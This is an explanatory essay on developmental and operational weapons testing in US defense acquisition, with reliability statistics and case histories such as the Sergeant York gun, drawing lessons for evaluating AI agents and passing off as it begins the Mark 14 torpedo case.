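# Developmental and operational testing in US defense acquisition, and what they suggest for assessing AI agents

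## Developmental and operational testing: what each asks and who does it

The US military tests a new weapon in two broad ways before buying it in quantity. During design, engineers carry out developmental testing to find faults and check whether the design meets technical requirements. They test single components, then larger assemblies, then the complete system, usually under controlled conditions. Operational testing comes later. Typical users operate the version they will receive under realistic conditions, and independent testers judge whether those users can do their mission with it.

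In such programs, designers have settled most of the design and the government has spent much of the development money by the time ordinary soldiers can take a complete weapon on a field exercise. Officials therefore have to rely on earlier tests to judge how the assembled system will do in use. These are tests of its parts, or of the whole system on a range where engineers control the conditions. Officials can misjudge the system because parts that work alone may not work together, or because a system that meets every written requirement may still be of little help to the people who have to fight with it.

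### How the two kinds differ

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes developmental testing as a source of feedback on a system's design and combat capabilities before initial production or deployment. Both contractors and the government conduct developmental testing. Only the government conducts operational testing, which evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. The table shows how the two typically differ.

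| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the design work, and does it meet its technical requirements? | Can a unit that has this system do its mission? |
| Test article | Anything from one component to a complete prototype | For the main test, a system with the same configuration that users will receive |
| Users | Mostly engineers and specialist test crews | Trained but typical military users |
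| Environment | Laboratory or test range, with most conditions under the testers' control | The field, with realistic threats, weather and supporting systems |
| Criterion of success | The specification: a technical requirement, often part of a contract, that testers can check under controlled conditions | Success at the mission, and the ability to keep the system in use |
| Tester | The contractor, the program office and the service's developmental testers | The service's operational test agency, often under Pentagon oversight |

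An operational test agency is a military service's own test organization, separate from the office that develops the system. Its commander reports to the chief of the service, not to the program manager, whose budget and schedule depend on the result. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, and the director's staff (the Pentagon's operational test office) oversee the agencies' tests of selected programs and report on them to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The under secretary for research and engineering sets policy for developmental testing.

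Both developmental and operational testing can cover a component or a whole system, although people often equate the first with component testing and the second with whole-system testing. A test pilot who flies a complete fighter to check whether its rate of climb meets the contract is doing developmental testing. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the law that established the director's post, defines operational testing as the field test, "under realistic combat conditions," of any item of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of a "key component" of one, to determine its effectiveness and suitability for use by typical military users.

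The level of assembly and the criterion of success can therefore vary independently. An engineer can check a radar on a bench against its specified range, and can also check the finished vehicle that carries it against the vehicle's own specifications. Soldiers can try out a new radio in the field to see whether it helps them, long before anyone installs it in its intended vehicle. In practice the two tend to change together, along with the crew, the weather, the enemy and the organization that evaluates the results. When a weapon does well in developmental tests and badly in an operational one, the results alone do not show which of these changes was responsible.

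### One program from component to full production

As an ordinary example of the sequence, suppose the Army wants an armored vehicle that can shoot down drones and helicopters, and the contract requires a radar that detects a small drone at ten kilometers.

The contractor's engineers start by testing parts. They measure the radar's range, fire the gun from a fixed mount and run the software on test data. The operational test agency is already involved at this stage, though it may not have a vehicle to drive yet. In an early operational assessment, its staff read design documents and early test data and warn the program manager of risks to the eventual mission, such as a crew of three having enough work for four people.

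Testing then moves to subsystems and prototypes. Engineers connect the radar to the turret in a laboratory, then mount both on a vehicle and take it to a range. They fly target drones along planned paths and record detection distance, hits and hours between breakdowns. This is still developmental testing, although the test article is now a whole weapon. In parallel, testers conduct live-fire testing, shooting at components and eventually at a combat-loaded vehicle to learn what enemy weapons would do to it.

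Before production begins, the operational test agency may run an operational assessment, in which trained soldiers use pre-production vehicles in conditions as realistic as the program can manage. The results inform the decision to start low-rate initial production, a limited first run. Some of the vehicles from that run then go to the initial operational test. A unit uses them in the field with its own mechanics and radios, against an opposing force that chooses its own approach routes. The agency reports on how the unit did, and the director sends a separate report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Pentagon may decide on full-rate production only after both reports. Follow-on tests come later, when the vehicle, its mission or the threat changes, or when someone has to verify a repair.

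Real programs overlap these stages. In what the Pentagon calls integrated testing, developmental and operational testers use data from the same event, which saves money and can expose a mission problem while a redesign is still cheap. DVIDS's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, an account from the Army's test command, gives the example of SGT STOUT, an air-defense vehicle. The command collected operational data while a unit trained with the vehicle, in support of a full-rate production decision planned for fiscal year 2026. The Army says the process up to initial fielding took four years, compared with the seven to fifteen it would once have taken. That faster schedule does not by itself show how well the data predict performance in combat.

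### What an operational test must include

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually cited as DoD Instruction 5000.98, sets out the detailed rules. Its definitions determine what a good result means.

Operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can execute and support its missions. The definition concerns the unit's performance, so a radar that detects drones at ten kilometers contributes nothing to effectiveness if the crew cannot tell a hostile drone from a friendly one in time to fire. The definition also requires the environment to be contested, meaning that an enemy is trying to detect, deceive or destroy the force; congested, as when many transmitters crowd the same radio frequencies; and constrained, as when regulations limit the available airspace or spectrum.

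Operational suitability is the degree to which users can put a system into the field and keep it there. It covers reliability, availability, maintenance, transport, safety, staffing, documentation, training and the fit between the machine and its operator. A weapon that is effective when it works can still be unsuitable if it is out of service too often.

Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. The Department of Defense breaks this down into how easily an enemy can find and engage the system, how much damage a hit does, how many people it hurts, and how quickly the crew can recover. Attacks include cyberattacks and jamming as well as physical attacks. A weapon's lethality is the degree to which it disables or destroys its target.

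To support such judgments, an initial operational test must use a production- or fielding-representative test article, meaning one with the same configuration as the system users will receive. For hardware, the manufacturer must use the parts, tools and processes intended for full production and install the intended production software, and draft maintenance manuals must be ready. For software, the test covers the hardware and software intended for deployment, along with representative network operations and cybersecurity support. The system also includes the manuals, training, help desk and upgrades.

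The people and surroundings must be representative too. Department of Defense policy calls for trained operators, including the staff who would defend the system's networks, and for scenarios based on how the services plan to fight. The conditions must span the natural and man-made environments the system will meet, including relevant extremes, and the threats that planners expect during its lifetime. Testing must run end to end, with every other system that users need to use this one. If the vehicle depends on a distant radar for warning, the test must include the link to that radar.

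No test meets all of this fully. Testers can't fire real enemy missiles at a crewed vehicle, so they use surrogates, and they always have a small number of vehicles and test days. Tests are therefore realistic only to a degree, and part of the director's job is to judge whether each test was adequate.

Besides the early operational assessments, operational assessments, initial operational tests and follow-on tests mentioned above, the instruction distinguishes a fifth type of operational test event, the operational demonstration. It is for programs on a faster route that the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. If such a program is going straight into use, the testers must plan the demonstration as they would an initial operational test. An operational assessment, by contrast, cannot replace the initial operational test on the standard route for major weapons or on the routes for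 software and business systems.

Operational testers may use data from developmental events, but they must first score the data under a formal procedure to decide whether they are good enough for operational use. They must also review data they have already accepted if a later change to hardware or software may have affected them. Systems that keep changing, including software-heavy and AI-enabled ones (which a separate manual covers), need more frequent follow-on testing.

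### Where the independence comes from

For much of the twentieth century, the services' developers strongly influenced how new weapons were tested. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which the Nixon administration had appointed to review the Pentagon's organization, criticized operational testing and urged that it be stronger and more independent. The Pentagon then directed each service to assign operational testing to an organization separate from its developers. The Navy already had one, and the Army and the Air Force set up theirs in the early 1970s.

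Congress went further in 1983 and created the director's post in a law dated September 24 that took effect on November 1, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. In 1985, during the office's early years, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after operational tests. In 1989 Congress moved the rules on test plans and the director's reports into their own section, now section 4171.

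Section 4171 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapon program from proceeding beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational test is complete. The test may not begin until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. Afterwards, the director must report an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production, the congressional defense committees must receive that report in exactly the same form as the Secretary did.

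The section does not require the report to be favorable. The Pentagon may put a weapon into full production even after the director has found it ineffective, as long as the test took place and Congress has the findings. The section leaves the decision to the officials who run the department and to Congress, which controls its funding.

The limits on contractors are stricter. No employee of the company that makes a major weapon may take part in conducting its initial operational test, except that people whom the Secretary plans to have operate, maintain or support the system in combat may do the same work in the test. For example, if company technicians will repair a radar in wartime, they should also repair it in the test, so that the test reflects how the system will be used in the field. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system also may not help set the criteria for data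 collection, performance assessment or evaluation, unless its only role was testing for the federal government. The director needs a written waiver to hire a contractor covered by this restriction for advice on the system's testing.

Under the same law, an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation or a reading of program documents does not count as the required operational test. Testers may still use models for conditions that no test range can reproduce, such as a mass missile attack, but the Department of Defense first requires evidence that the models represent the real world well enough for that use, with an estimate of their uncertainty. Officials accredit a model only for a particular set of conditions.

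The director has some protection from the people whose programs are being tested. Under section 139 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian to the post with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition and may take their views directly to the Secretary. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be in charge of it, which keeps the office from evaluating its own work.

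### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The December 2024 instruction appears to still be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists no revision of it. But in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, and GAO reported in March 2026 that officials planned to rewrite the department's test policies by the end of the year.

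The annual defense act of December 18, 2025 changed the statutes more. Section 139, as given in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, now requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. That is in slight tension with the director's independence, although the language on independence remains. Congress also told the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, seven months after Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

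The text of section 4171 is unchanged in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a copy updated in September 2026. But section 218 of the 2025 act, which appears there as a note, directs the Secretary to set up an alternative test route. Programs on this route are exempt from any requirement to hold a milestone-specific operational test, and the section names the initial operational test as an example. Instead, the services must plan developmental and operational testing around one set of objectives and collect raw data continuously from prototypes and fielded systems. The director may see all the data and must evaluate them independently, but may not insist on a particular test plan or on approving tests in advance.

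The exemption covers programs that the Secretary designates and any program "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the day the act became law. The scope of that phrase is unclear, since almost every modern weapon depends on software. On a broad reading, a separate operational test before full production would no longer be the legal default for many new programs. Supporters can argue that a system that changes every few weeks needs continuous evaluation more than one large test. The drawback is that the new route has no fixed point at which production must wait for an independent verdict.

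### The corresponding terms for AI

People who assess artificial intelligence face a similar pair of gaps. An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as an answer. For longer work, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for using them. The model and scaffold together form an AI agent, which can carry out tasks of many steps, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program. Testing the model alone on a fixed set of questions covers only part of the agent, usually against something like a specification, but the people who deploy the agent want to know how the whole agent will perform when they use it. AI assessors also have a purpose that weapon testers seldom share. They may want to support an inability claim, which is a claim within a safety case that a system cannot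 do some dangerous thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. This is an upper-bound claim, that the system can do at most this much, whereas weapon testers mostly look for evidence for a lower-bound claim, that the system performs at least this well. A test that suits one of these purposes may not suit the other.

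## Why results for parts may not predict the whole

The most direct way to estimate a weapon's reliability from tests of its parts is to multiply. Suppose that the weapon works only if every part works, and that the failure of one part makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. Its reliability R, the probability that it works for a stated time under stated conditions, is then the product of the parts' reliabilities:

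R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Engineers say that parts are in series if the system fails when any one of them fails, and in parallel if they can stand in for one another.

Textbook writers usually credit this product rule to Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 missile during the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten V-1s all failed even though their parts were of high quality, and that Lusser derived the rule after the developers called him in. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* also places him in the V-1 test program. Both accounts were written later, and the rule is elementary probability, so Lusser is probably credited for applying it to missiles.

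Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, used Lusser's rule without mentioning him. The rule multiplies the reliabilities of components in series to get the reliability of the whole. A missile with 50 such components, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 works about 5% of the time. Planners accepted that about 5% of piloted aircraft would abort a mission. To fail no more often than that, a missile with 50 components would need an average component reliability of 99.9%.

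Multiplying reliabilities gives the right answer only if the product includes everything that has to work. In an invented system of ten parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, the product is 0.90. But the parts also have to work together, and if each one exchanges power, data or force with every other, there are 45 interfaces. If each interface has a reliability of 0.995, and so fails half as often as a part, all 45 work with probability 0.80, and the system's reliability falls to 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. Engineers who had tested only the parts would expect about one failure in ten missions, but users would see more than one in four. Few real systems connect every part to every other, but the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so interfaces matter more as systems get larger.

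Small samples add a further error. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, considered explosive spacecraft devices that are destroyed when tested. Suppose twenty devices from one lot have all worked, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. Benedict's formula then gives a 68% chance of success for a system in which ten more devices from that lot must all work. According to *How Errors in Component Reliability Affect System Reliability*, the number of tests per component has to grow faster than the square of the number of components for the calculated reliability to converge on the true one.

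### Retries and backups

Multiplying the success rates of single tries can also make a system look much worse than it is. Suppose an AI agent has to complete five steps in order, and each try at a step succeeds with probability 0.2. With one try per step, the agent completes all five about once in 3,125 runs. Now suppose it gets up to ten independent tries at each step, each still with a 0.2 chance of success, and can check perfectly whether each one worked. It fails a step only if all ten tries fail, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. It therefore gets through each step with probability 0.89 and all five with probability 0.57.

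The 57% depends on both assumptions, and real systems seldom satisfy either. Tries tend to fail together, because whatever made the first one fail is often still there for the second. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of being impossible for the agent, and each try at a possible step succeeds with probability 0.4. The average for a single try is still 0.2, but with ten tries the agent now gets through a step only half the time, and through the whole chain 3% of the time. If the tries at a step always succeed or fail together, ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

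Imperfect checks can do similar damage. If the check passes one wrong result in ten, the agent sometimes carries an error forward and never corrects it. The chain then succeeds 15% of the time, and unlimited tries would raise this only to 19%. Rejecting correct results does less damage. If the check rejects one correct result in ten but passes no wrong ones, the chain succeeds 48% of the time, provided the agent can redo the step.

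| Tries per step | Assumptions | One step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No retry | 20% | 0.03% |
| 10 | Independent tries, perfect check | 89% | 57% |
| 10 | Independent tries, check rejects 1 correct result in 10 | 86% | 48% |
| 10 | Independent tries, check passes 1 wrong result in 10 | 69% | 15% |
| 10 | Half of steps impossible, perfect check | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | Half of steps impossible, check passes 1 wrong result in 10 | 43% | 1.5% |

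Hardware engineers meet the same problem with backups. Carhart's example is a missile guidance system that works 75% of the time. Adding an identical system that takes over when the first fails raises the figure to 94%, if the switching device is reliable and the two systems fail independently. But the systems might both always work on half of the missions and each work only half the time on the rest because of, say, severe vibration. Each would still have an average reliability of 75%, but the pair would reach only 87.5%.

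Programmers have tried to get the benefit of backups by writing several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, report that experiments had not shown the expected gain, because the versions failed on the same inputs. They also consider it impractical to test whether a given set of versions has this problem.

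### What changes on assembly

Assembly can also change the reliability of each part, which we have so far treated as fixed. A reliability figure describes a part under particular conditions, and those conditions may differ in the assembled system.

Software shows this most clearly, because its reliability depends on its inputs. Hamlet and colleagues describe a component that fails on 10% of inputs at or below zero, 2% of inputs above 100, and none in between. Its reliability can therefore be anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on what it receives from the component before it. In their example, the first component computes a square root and never outputs a negative number, so the second component's failures on negative inputs don't appear. If a programmer replaced the first component with one whose outputs were mostly negative, the second would fail more often, even though its code had not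 changed.

Hardware can face different loads and surroundings in use than in testing. Carhart noted that heat in flight can make the performance of electron tubes vary far more than it does under laboratory conditions. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defense testing by a panel of statisticians and engineers, gives a more detailed example. Paul Ellner, of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, told the panel about a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still, ran on the base's power supply and had contractor technicians as operators. In the operational test, military personnel operated moving vehicles that ran on their own power. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate in the developmental test and 60.4% in the operational test. These are shares of all failures, so they do not show how much more often the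 turret itself failed, and they do not separate the effects of motion, power supply and crew.

Some faults appear only after engineers have repaired others. The first V-2, a German ballistic missile, rose three feet and exploded, and the next two exploded at 16,000 feet. While rockets were failing that early, the developers could learn little about later stages of flight. Later, about half of the rockets that launched successfully broke up in the air, and the developers needed a study with about 300 launches to trace the breakups to an aerodynamic deficiency. An estimate that counts only known faults is therefore likely to be too optimistic early in a program.

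Users and maintenance crews also affect the result. By Carhart's figures, V-2s that German units fired in combat were about 75% reliable, while only 32 of the 68 captured V-2s that Americans fired after the war succeeded (47%). Of the 36 failures, 23 occurred during launching. Inexperience alone may not explain the difference, because German specialists helped with the American firings and the captured rockets may have deteriorated. But the design was broadly the same, and no single reliability figure for its parts would have predicted both results. The National Research Council's panel pointed out that operators in developmental tests often know the sequence of events in advance.

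An opponent can also change a system's reliability by choosing the conditions it faces. Suppose an air-defense vehicle always stops drones from nine directions and never from a tenth. Its reliability is 0.9 when drones are equally likely to come from any of the ten, but falls to zero once an enemy finds the tenth and attacks only from there. Reliability in the worst conditions an intelligent opponent can create may therefore matter more than average reliability.

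A system may also operate for longer than its parts were tested. A part that survives a ten-hour test 99% of the time would survive 100 hours about 90% of the time if its failure rate stayed constant, and less often if wear increased that rate. Operational tests are little better than developmental ones at revealing such failures, because they cover a small part of a system's service life and, according to the panel, are poorly suited to finding fatigue and aging.

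### When component results do predict the whole

Component evidence can still be good evidence. It supports a numerical prediction for the whole when these conditions hold:

- The engineers' model of the system is complete, with interfaces, backups and retries as well as parts.
- Each part met in testing the inputs, loads and operating times that it will meet in the assembled system, or testers measured it separately in each range and can weight the results to match its use.
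- The parts fail independently, or testers know how often they fail together.
- Nobody has changed the parts or their connections since the tests.
- The whole succeeds whenever its parts work as specified. The product rule can't cover mistakes by the crew.

Familiar electronic equipment can come fairly close to meeting them. According to the textbook chapter *Reliability Analysis During the Design Phase (Nonrepairable Elements up to System Failure)*, the failure rates that an experienced reliability engineer predicts for equipment and systems often agree with field data to within a factor of two. This is a practitioner's general observation, and it concerns how often equipment breaks down rather than whether it accomplishes its mission.

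Hamlet and colleagues propose that developers publish a software component's failure rate for each class of input. A system designer could then work out which classes the component will receive and weight the rates accordingly. The designer would also have to analyze the code that joins the components, which Hamlet and colleagues advise keeping as simple as possible. In theory, this method accounts for changes in inputs, but it does not yet cover backups that fail together.

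Weapon testers can reweight results too. If a tenth of the test runs were over rough ground but four-fifths of missions will be, analysts can give failures there more weight. In the turret case, weighting the developmental results to match expected use raised the turret's share of the failure rate from 8% to 23.9%, still far below the 60.4% in the operational test. Reweighting can correct only the proportions of conditions that testers sampled, so it can't supply data on the effects of motion if the vehicle stood still throughout its test.

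An analyst who doubts the model can combine data from subsystem and full-system tests. In *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, Maranzano and Spall (2022) estimate the subsystem reliabilities that best fit both sets of results together. They point out that a model may omit a subsystem or treat two dependent subsystems as independent. Such errors bias estimates made from subsystem tests alone. Using only full-system tests avoids this bias, but those tests are expensive and sometimes destroy the system. Maranzano and Spall therefore recommend a mixture of the two when the model is uncertain.

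*The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, an article from the 1950s, argues that missiles face too many stresses at once for laboratory tests to establish their reliability, but that flights of the complete missile give useful estimates. Flights are a poor way to find the cause of a failure, however. In the American V-2 firings, investigators established the cause of only six of the 36 failures. Developers therefore need component tests to find and repair faults, even where those tests are weak evidence about the whole.

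### How many trials a claim needs

Testing the whole system avoids many of these assumptions, but it brings back the problem of small samples. Suppose a system succeeds with probability R and its trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. If testers see such a run, they can rule out every value of R that would have made it very unlikely. To support a reliability of at least R with confidence C, they need enough trials that

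Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R.

For a reliability of 0.9 at 80% confidence, the formula gives 15.3, so testers need 16 trials without a failure. A system with a reliability of exactly 0.9 would pass all 16 trials 18.5% of the time, and a less reliable system would do so less often. The 80% describes how often the procedure would reject a system with a reliability of 0.9, not the probability that the tested system is good. One failure raises the required number of trials from 16 to 29.

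Benedict traces this method to Western Electric and Bell Telephone engineers in the 1920s, who used it to check whether incoming shipments were as good as earlier ones. A single test result supports many pairs of reliability and confidence. For example, five trials without a failure support 80% reliability at 67% confidence, or 90% at 41%, so a reliability figure means little without its confidence level. Supporting a reliability as high as 99.9% at 70% confidence would take about 1,200 samples, which Benedict considered too expensive in many cases.

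The formula can also be reversed to support an upper limit on a success rate. If a system succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a success rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials without a success. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. After n operations without a given complication, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

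Suppose engineers test each of ten different parts sixteen times without a failure. If the product rule holds, those 160 part tests support a claim that the complete system is at least 0.9 reliable, at 80% confidence, just as sixteen trials of the complete system without a failure would. But in the example with 45 interfaces, the system's true reliability was 0.72. All 160 part tests would still pass about one time in five. Sixteen trials of the complete system would all succeed less than once in 180 times, so testing the whole system would almost certainly reveal a problem.

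Both bounds hold only for the conditions that the testers sampled. Sixteen successes in dry weather don't bound the success rate in snow. If the 299 failed attempts were repeated runs of a few tasks, they are much weaker evidence about other tasks than 299 attempts at tasks drawn independently from the whole range. The bounds also depend on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a single try, a 1% success rate means about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Testers who want to bound the chance that a system succeeds within 100 tries have to count each set of 100 as one trial, or show that further tries would not help.

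Averages can hide differences between the conditions that testers sampled. The National Research Council's 2015 panel therefore advised testers to report separate failure rates where, for example, a system does well at ordinary temperatures and badly in heat. The council's earlier report, *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), recommended testing in the most stressful situations in which a system can barely succeed. Analysts can then estimate performance in milder situations by interpolating between results instead of extrapolating beyond them. Interpolation works best when performance changes gradually between conditions. It is less safe for software, which can work on one input and fail on a very similar one.

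## Case histories of weapons that passed tests and fell short in use

In the first half of 1985 the Army checked production models of its new Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun against the contract specifications and had soldiers use them to defend a force in simulated combat. The gun met most of the specifications, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August because it had done too little to protect the force. Both tests used the same model within a few months, so it is fairly easy to separate meeting a specification from succeeding at a mission.

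The Army wanted a weapon that could fight alongside tanks near the front and shoot down helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. Three soldiers operated it, and a radar and a computer directed its two 40-millimeter guns. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion.

### Proven parts in a new weapon

According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army hoped to have the weapon in service by October 1983, about six and a half years after the program began. To save time, it told the two competing contractors, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, to use subsystems that already worked in other weapons. Both had to use the M48A5 tank chassis, and each chose a mature radar and gun. Officials expected proven subsystems to reduce design problems and leave integration as the main task.

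Integrating the subsystems was harder than expected. The prototypes that arrived for testing in 1980 were so immature that the Army dropped a planned 30-day demonstration, and the competitive test finished about two months late. GAO attributed the difficulty both to joining the major subsystems and to using them in a weapon they had not originally been designed for.

GAO did not count how many faults came from each cause, but integration does not explain all of them. Some subsystems were themselves unreliable in the 1985 tests, whatever their earlier record. The power and actuation subsystem was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures but averaged 36.

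### How production came before a realistic test

The Army supervised early development lightly. Its staff met each contractor for two days every quarter and otherwise relied mainly on the contractors' own reports. The Army set 12 firm requirements and let the contractors trade 43 others against cost. Ford, for example, left out night vision to keep the price down.

The Army scheduled only one government test before choosing a winner, a 1980 competition that combined developmental and operational testing. Both prototypes had many shortcomings. Ford won, and its May 1981 contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. Each option came due on a set date, regardless of how well the gun performed. A further test that ended in January 1982 did not show that Ford had corrected all the faults, but officials decided that it had made enough progress, and production began that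 May.

At that point the Army had not tested the gun in cold weather or measured its durability under battlefield stress. It had also put off fully evaluating whether soldiers could operate and maintain the gun, what tactics they should use, and how effective it would be as part of a larger force.

Later attempts to fill these gaps went badly. The Army's test agencies planned seven months of reliability and durability testing in 1982, but they stopped after three attempts to show that the Sergeant York prototype was ready, and judged it unsuitable for testing. Defense officials said at the time that constant testing had nearly worn out some of its subsystems and that it lacked features of the production model. The contractor and the Army's project manager then directed some reliability tests themselves, according to GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and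 Maintainability*. Connor (1984), testifying to a Senate committee for GAO, described a durability test for which the Army had planned 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles of driving. Testers fired about 3,600 rounds and drove the gun less than 300 miles because it broke down frequently. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned.

GAO had urged caution in several reports. The Department of Defense replied that the technical risks did not justify a delay and that keeping to the schedule would save money. A delay would have meant losing the fixed prices, which were an advantage, and costs stayed under control until the cancellation. But GAO concluded that officials gave too much weight to keeping those prices.

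In July 1984, on the Secretary of Defense's orders, the Army tried out three production guns for five days at Fort Bliss, Texas, in conditions as close to operational as it could arrange. By Connor's account, the crews worked well despite limited training. They hit moving targets and could detect and track several aircraft at once, even against electronic countermeasures. But the gun had trouble keeping up with tanks and did less well against countermeasures at longer distances. The contractor maintained and repaired the guns. Some Army officials doubted that the event should count as an operational test, because it lacked trained troops, established tactics and spare parts. GAO later called the results inconclusive.

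The first test in a realistic battlefield environment began in April 1985, almost three years after the decision to start production. Skipping earlier tests had not made the program fast. When it was canceled, the Army expected the gun to enter service in March 1987, ten years after the program began.

### What the specifications covered

The developmental test ran from December 1984 to May 1985 at three sites. The gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%. That percentage weights every specification equally, but Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. These included the unreliable power and actuation subsystem, a problem with the fuze meant to explode a shell near its target, and failures to identify certain incoming objects correctly. The gun as a whole ran for an estimated 21 hours between failures that would affect a mission,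 while the specification called for 37. Someone who read the individual results could therefore have predicted that the gun would often be out of service.

The total was less useful for judging the gun's other main weakness, its limited range. In the operational test, helicopters hovered beyond that range and fired effectively at the force the gun was defending. The Department of Defense told GAO that the helicopters had stood off at distances greater than the system was designed for. Ford could probably have met all 163 specifications without solving this problem.

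The warranty required Ford to correct, at no extra cost to the Army, any fault in design, integration, materials or workmanship that kept the gun from meeting its specifications. This was generous for its time, since most weapon warranties left out design faults. But the warranty had the same limit, because the developmental test, under controlled conditions, was the only basis for deciding whether Ford had complied. Ford had no obligation to fix a shortcoming that appeared only in operational testing.

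A warranty written this way is practical because a company can agree in advance to a number that engineers will measure under known conditions. Mission success also depends on weather, terrain and enemy countermeasures, as GAO noted, and on the Army's own crews and tactics. If a unit lost too many tanks, the Army and Ford could argue at length about who was responsible. GAO thought a gun that met its specifications would probably also be somewhat better in the field, which seems right. The warranty protected the Army from paying for repairs, but it did not cover a gun that met specifications the Army had gotten wrong.

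Congress used a similar standard. According to Time, it released more money only on condition that Weinberger certify that the gun "meets or exceeds the performance specifications of its contract."

### Different conclusions from the same trials

The operational test compared the Sergeant York with the Vulcan, the older gun it was to replace, in 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. The Army had decided beforehand to call the new gun effective if the defended force's losses to air attack were 27 to 36% lower than with the Vulcan.

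Army evaluators disagreed about how to analyze the trials. The Combat Developments Experimentation Center, an Army test organization in California, thought that conditions had varied too much for 51 trials to support a sound conclusion. It gave more weight to over 1,200 opportunities to engage an aircraft, and it found the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency kept to the original measure but excluded trials in which, in its judgment, the aircraft had posed no threat. It found that the gun met the criteria but acknowledged that the criteria had limitations. The Army's official position, which the Secretary of the Army's office completed on August 22, was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but had some shortcomings.

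Each method has a weakness. The 1,200 engagements were not independent, because those within one trial shared the same crews, ground and weather. Excluding trials made a small sample smaller and gave the evaluators some influence over the result, even if each exclusion was reasonable. The Department of Defense objected to GAO's account of three evaluations that grew steadily more favorable. It said that the first was a quick look before all the data were ready and that the later ones used better information.

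The Pentagon's newly established operational test office reviewed the same data. It agreed that the Sergeant York was an improvement on the Vulcan but found that it did not adequately protect the force. The Army itself accepted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering at long range. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the test should measure improvement over the Vulcan, a poor predecessor, or adequate protection of the force.

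The evidence on suitability was clearer. The gun was supposed to be available 90% of the time. The Army's operational test agency found that it was available at most 64% of the time, and estimated 33% when it included time spent waiting for supplies and administration. Repairs took two hours on average, against a requirement of one hour or less. The operational test office judged the gun unsuitable for combat.

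Weinberger accepted the office's evaluation and canceled the program. He said that the gun offered only marginal improvements over existing weapons and that ending the program would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*. Ford had delivered 64 of the 146 guns the Army had ordered.

The Sergeant York's problems came from assembly, from individual subsystems, and from a specification that did not cover the threat. Operational testing caught them, but late. An early assessment might have found the range problem before the gun was finished, by comparing the gun's range with the distance from which enemy helicopters were likely to fire.

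### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. The Navy had put it through extensive trials at its range in Newport, Rhode Island, and expected good results, but crews spent almost two years discovering its faults in combat. *Torpedoes*, a chapter in Rowland and Boyd's official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, explains why the trials had not revealed these faults.

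The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the charge beneath a ship when it sensed the ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field, but it sometimes went off too early. The torpedo also had a contact exploder for direct hits, but the firing pin could stick when the torpedo struck hard.

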